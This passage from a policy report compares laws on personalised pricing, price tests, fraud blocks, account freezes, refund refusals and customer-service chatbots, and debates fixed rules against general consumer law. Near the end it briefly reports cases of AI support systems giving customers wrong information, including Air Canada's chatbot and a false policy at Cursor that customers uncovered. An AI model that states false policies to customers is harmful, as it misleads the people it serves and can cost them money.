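Whether a personalised discount is legal can depend on the exceptions in each state's law. For example, a shop might list an item at $4.40 for everyone and send a 40-cent coupon only to people who live near a rival store. Connecticut exempts offers meant to attract or keep customers if the shop posts the terms prominently. The pending New York bill would probably forbid this coupon, because it allows personal discounts only on narrower grounds, such as loyalty programme membership or past purchases from the same seller. The shop might argue that the addresses only showed local demand, for which the bill makes an exception.

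#### Would the rules reach a random test?

The Instacart volunteers saw different prices, though the company said it had assigned shoppers to groups at random and used no personal data. New York's notice rule may or may not cover such a test, possibly depending on how the software assigns shoppers to groups.

In one design for a price test, the software randomly shows $4.00 or $4.40 each time a page loads. It uses no information about the shopper, so no notice is due. In another, the software puts a shopper's account number through a formula that yields a number from 0 to 99, and shows $4.40 if the result is 50 or more. The result has nothing to do with her income or habits. She sees the same price on every visit, which makes the test easier to analyse.

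The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), the text of the law, defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. An account number fits that definition and the algorithm uses it, so the law, read literally, would require a notice for the second test. But a court might decide that lawmakers meant prices based on what a firm knows about a person, and that the account number here serves only to randomize. Proskauer, another law firm, thinks that pricing experiments may fall under the law if they rely on identifiable data.

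Instacart displayed the notice on some of its New York pages even though it denied using personal data in the tests. Its explanation on those pages, quoted by Godoy, mentioned random tests, fees based on the delivery address, and personalised incentives. A shopper who read the explanation still couldn't tell which of these had affected the price of her eggs, or whether she was paying more than her neighbour.

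The newer rules also depend on personal data, and the New York State Senate's pending bill, *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), would affect only the prices it defines as surveillance pricing. A price test that draws a new random number for every page would be legal under all the rules in the table, as would a price that is too high for everyone. A separate California law, AB 325, restricts pricing software that uses competitors' data, but it requires an agreement in restraint of trade or coercion. Two programs that independently learn not to undercut each other, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, would probably not be covered.

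General consumer law could reach further here than the special pricing laws. *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) argues that shoppers who open a product page reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else. On this view, a shop that personalises the price without disclosing it, and without explaining the basis for the price and the types of data used, is likely acting unfairly or deceptively. The statement concerns personalised prices, but random price tests also violate that expectation. The varying "original" prices for ketchup on Instacart raise the simpler question of whether the shop had ever charged them.

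The FTC can't ban personalised pricing outright, and its statement on the practice was still a proposal in August. The agency also concedes that no one has a good understanding of how common the practice is or how it affects consumers overall.

### Risk assessments and audits

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These duties include managing risks, keeping logs, declaring the system's accuracy and designing it so that people can oversee it. The high-risk category includes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness but excludes AI that detects financial fraud.

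Under the exception, two checks on the same order can be regulated differently. Suppose the customer asks to pay for her €80 headphones in instalments. One model estimates whether she will repay, and another estimates whether the order is fraudulent. Both may use her address, device and payment history, and either can block the purchase, but only the credit model counts as high-risk. There are reasons to treat them differently, since a fraud check has to adapt quickly to criminals and also protects cardholders. But those reasons don't reduce the harm to an honest customer whose purchase is blocked by the fraud check.

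The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary pricing software, refund agents or customer service chatbots. Since August 2026 the Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but this requirement doesn't address the accuracy of their refund decisions.

Even the credit duties don't apply yet. Digital Policy Alert records that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028.

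The GDPR fills part of the gap. A firm must assess the risks in advance if it systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions about them on the results. A payment app that freezes accounts based on a fraud score would normally have to do this. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, and no rule requires it to leave a control group of flagged accounts unfrozen to find out how many honest customers it freezes.

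California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but firms have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties. A firm that uses software in place of human judgment for a "significant decision" will have to inform people and let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Elliott complains that this makes human review a way for companies to avoid a duty rather than a right for customers. For someone with a frozen account, though, an appeal may be more useful than an opt-out, which doesn't undo the freeze.

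The rules also require risk assessments, which firms have until the end of 2027 to complete for systems already in use. Significant decisions include granting or refusing financial services such as money transfers and deposit accounts, so freezing an account appears to qualify. However, California's privacy act exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already governs, so the act doesn't cover much of the data that banks and payment apps hold. Significant decisions also don't include those about prices and refunds in an ordinary shop.

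### Where each decision falls

| Decision | Review by a person | Notice or explanation | Required risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised price | EU and UK, in extreme cases | EU and New York; bans elsewhere | Rarely |
| Random test, or a price too high for everyone | None | Usually none under the pricing laws | None |
| Blocked payment | EU and UK, if the effect is serious | Same | Same, under data protection law |
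| Frozen account | EU and UK, probably; California in some cases | Same | Same |
| Refused refund | A person to talk to at large firms in California; little elsewhere | No special rule for automated refusals | Rarely |
| Closed dispute | EU, for content and suspended accounts | US, for errors in bank and payment-app transfers | Rarely |

The table covers only duties aimed at automation, personal data or complaint handling. Ordinary law still applies to the result, so a shop that owes a refund owes it whether an employee or an AI agent refused it. The duties in the table protect customers best when an account is frozen, which the customer already knows about, and worst on prices, where customers usually don't know that something is wrong.

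### Is general consumer law enough?

Opponents of fixed duties argue that the law already punishes bad outcomes and that such duties mainly slow useful automation. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, criticised a version of AB 1609 in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). That version would have required access to a human within five minutes and capped total waiting time at ten. The final law raises these limits to 15 minutes and an hour, accepts appointments, and excuses firms that adopt commercially reasonable standards. These changes address much of the objection, but a prosecutor now has to show that a company's standards were unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it exceeded a time limit.

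Bans can also prevent trades that benefit both sides. Steptoe, a law firm, gives the example of a coupon for something a customer hasn't bought for months. If the discount persuades her to buy it, she gets a product she wants and the shop makes a sale it would otherwise have lost.

The cost of human review depends heavily on whether the law requires it for every blocked payment or only when a customer asks. In the earlier example, a fraud check blocked 6,590 of every million payments. Reviewing each blocked payment for six minutes would take 659 hours and, at an illustrative €30 an hour, cost about €20,000, or two cents for each of the million payments. If only one blocked customer in ten asked for a review, the cost would be a tenth of that. Delay may be a bigger problem than cost, because a customer who wants headphones today won't wait until tomorrow for a decision.

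The other side replies that enforcement usually begins with a complaint, and consumers don't complain about errors they can't see. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) reports that lawmakers at a US Senate hearing in August 2026 heard how hard it is for consumers and regulators to identify personalised prices. Some of the new laws also give firms little reason to look for their own violations. New York's attorney general must first send a warning and allow time to fix the problem, and Maryland's consumer protection office must allow 45 days. Under those laws, a firm can wait until it is caught, stop the violation, and pay no penalty.

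The known cases give each side some support. Moffatt won against Air Canada under ordinary negligence law, with no special rule for chatbots, but only by keeping a screenshot and persisting for months. Cursor's customers exposed its false policy by talking to each other, and the company corrected it without being ordered to.

Volunteers, rather than a complaint or a legal notice, revealed Instacart's price tests in September 2025. The stores involved were outside New York, and that state's disclosure law took effect two months later. Instacart had already stopped the tests when New York's attorney general asked about them.

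Block's failures went on for years, even though customers knew their money was gone and many reported it. Fixed deadlines for investigating didn't prevent this, but they meant that an agency with access to Block's records could count the late claims on which Block hadn't paid a temporary refund. Under a general duty to treat customers fairly, the CFPB would first have had to argue about how long an investigation should take.

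Regulators can sometimes investigate without a complaint. In January 2026, California's attorney general began a sweep of companies to see whether their use of personal data for pricing broke the state's privacy law. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine retailers, airlines and app companies, including Walmart, Delta and Uber, to explain their prices, without accusing any of them. But someone first has to suspect a practice, and public attention to prices has made pricing practices easier to suspect than refund refusals or blocked payments.

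Known cases are also a biased test, because they include only errors that somebody found. None of the cases above involves a fraud check that blocked an honest shopper's payment, although the fraud figures suggest that this happens to very many shoppers. General law can do little for these shoppers while nobody knows who they are, and a right to request a review helps only those who use it.

The Digital Services Act requires many platforms to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, whether or not anyone complains. These reports must include indicators of how accurate the platforms' automated tools are and how often they may be wrong. No comparable EU rule covers blocked payments or refused refunds. If one did, firms would need control groups or random audits to measure their error rates.
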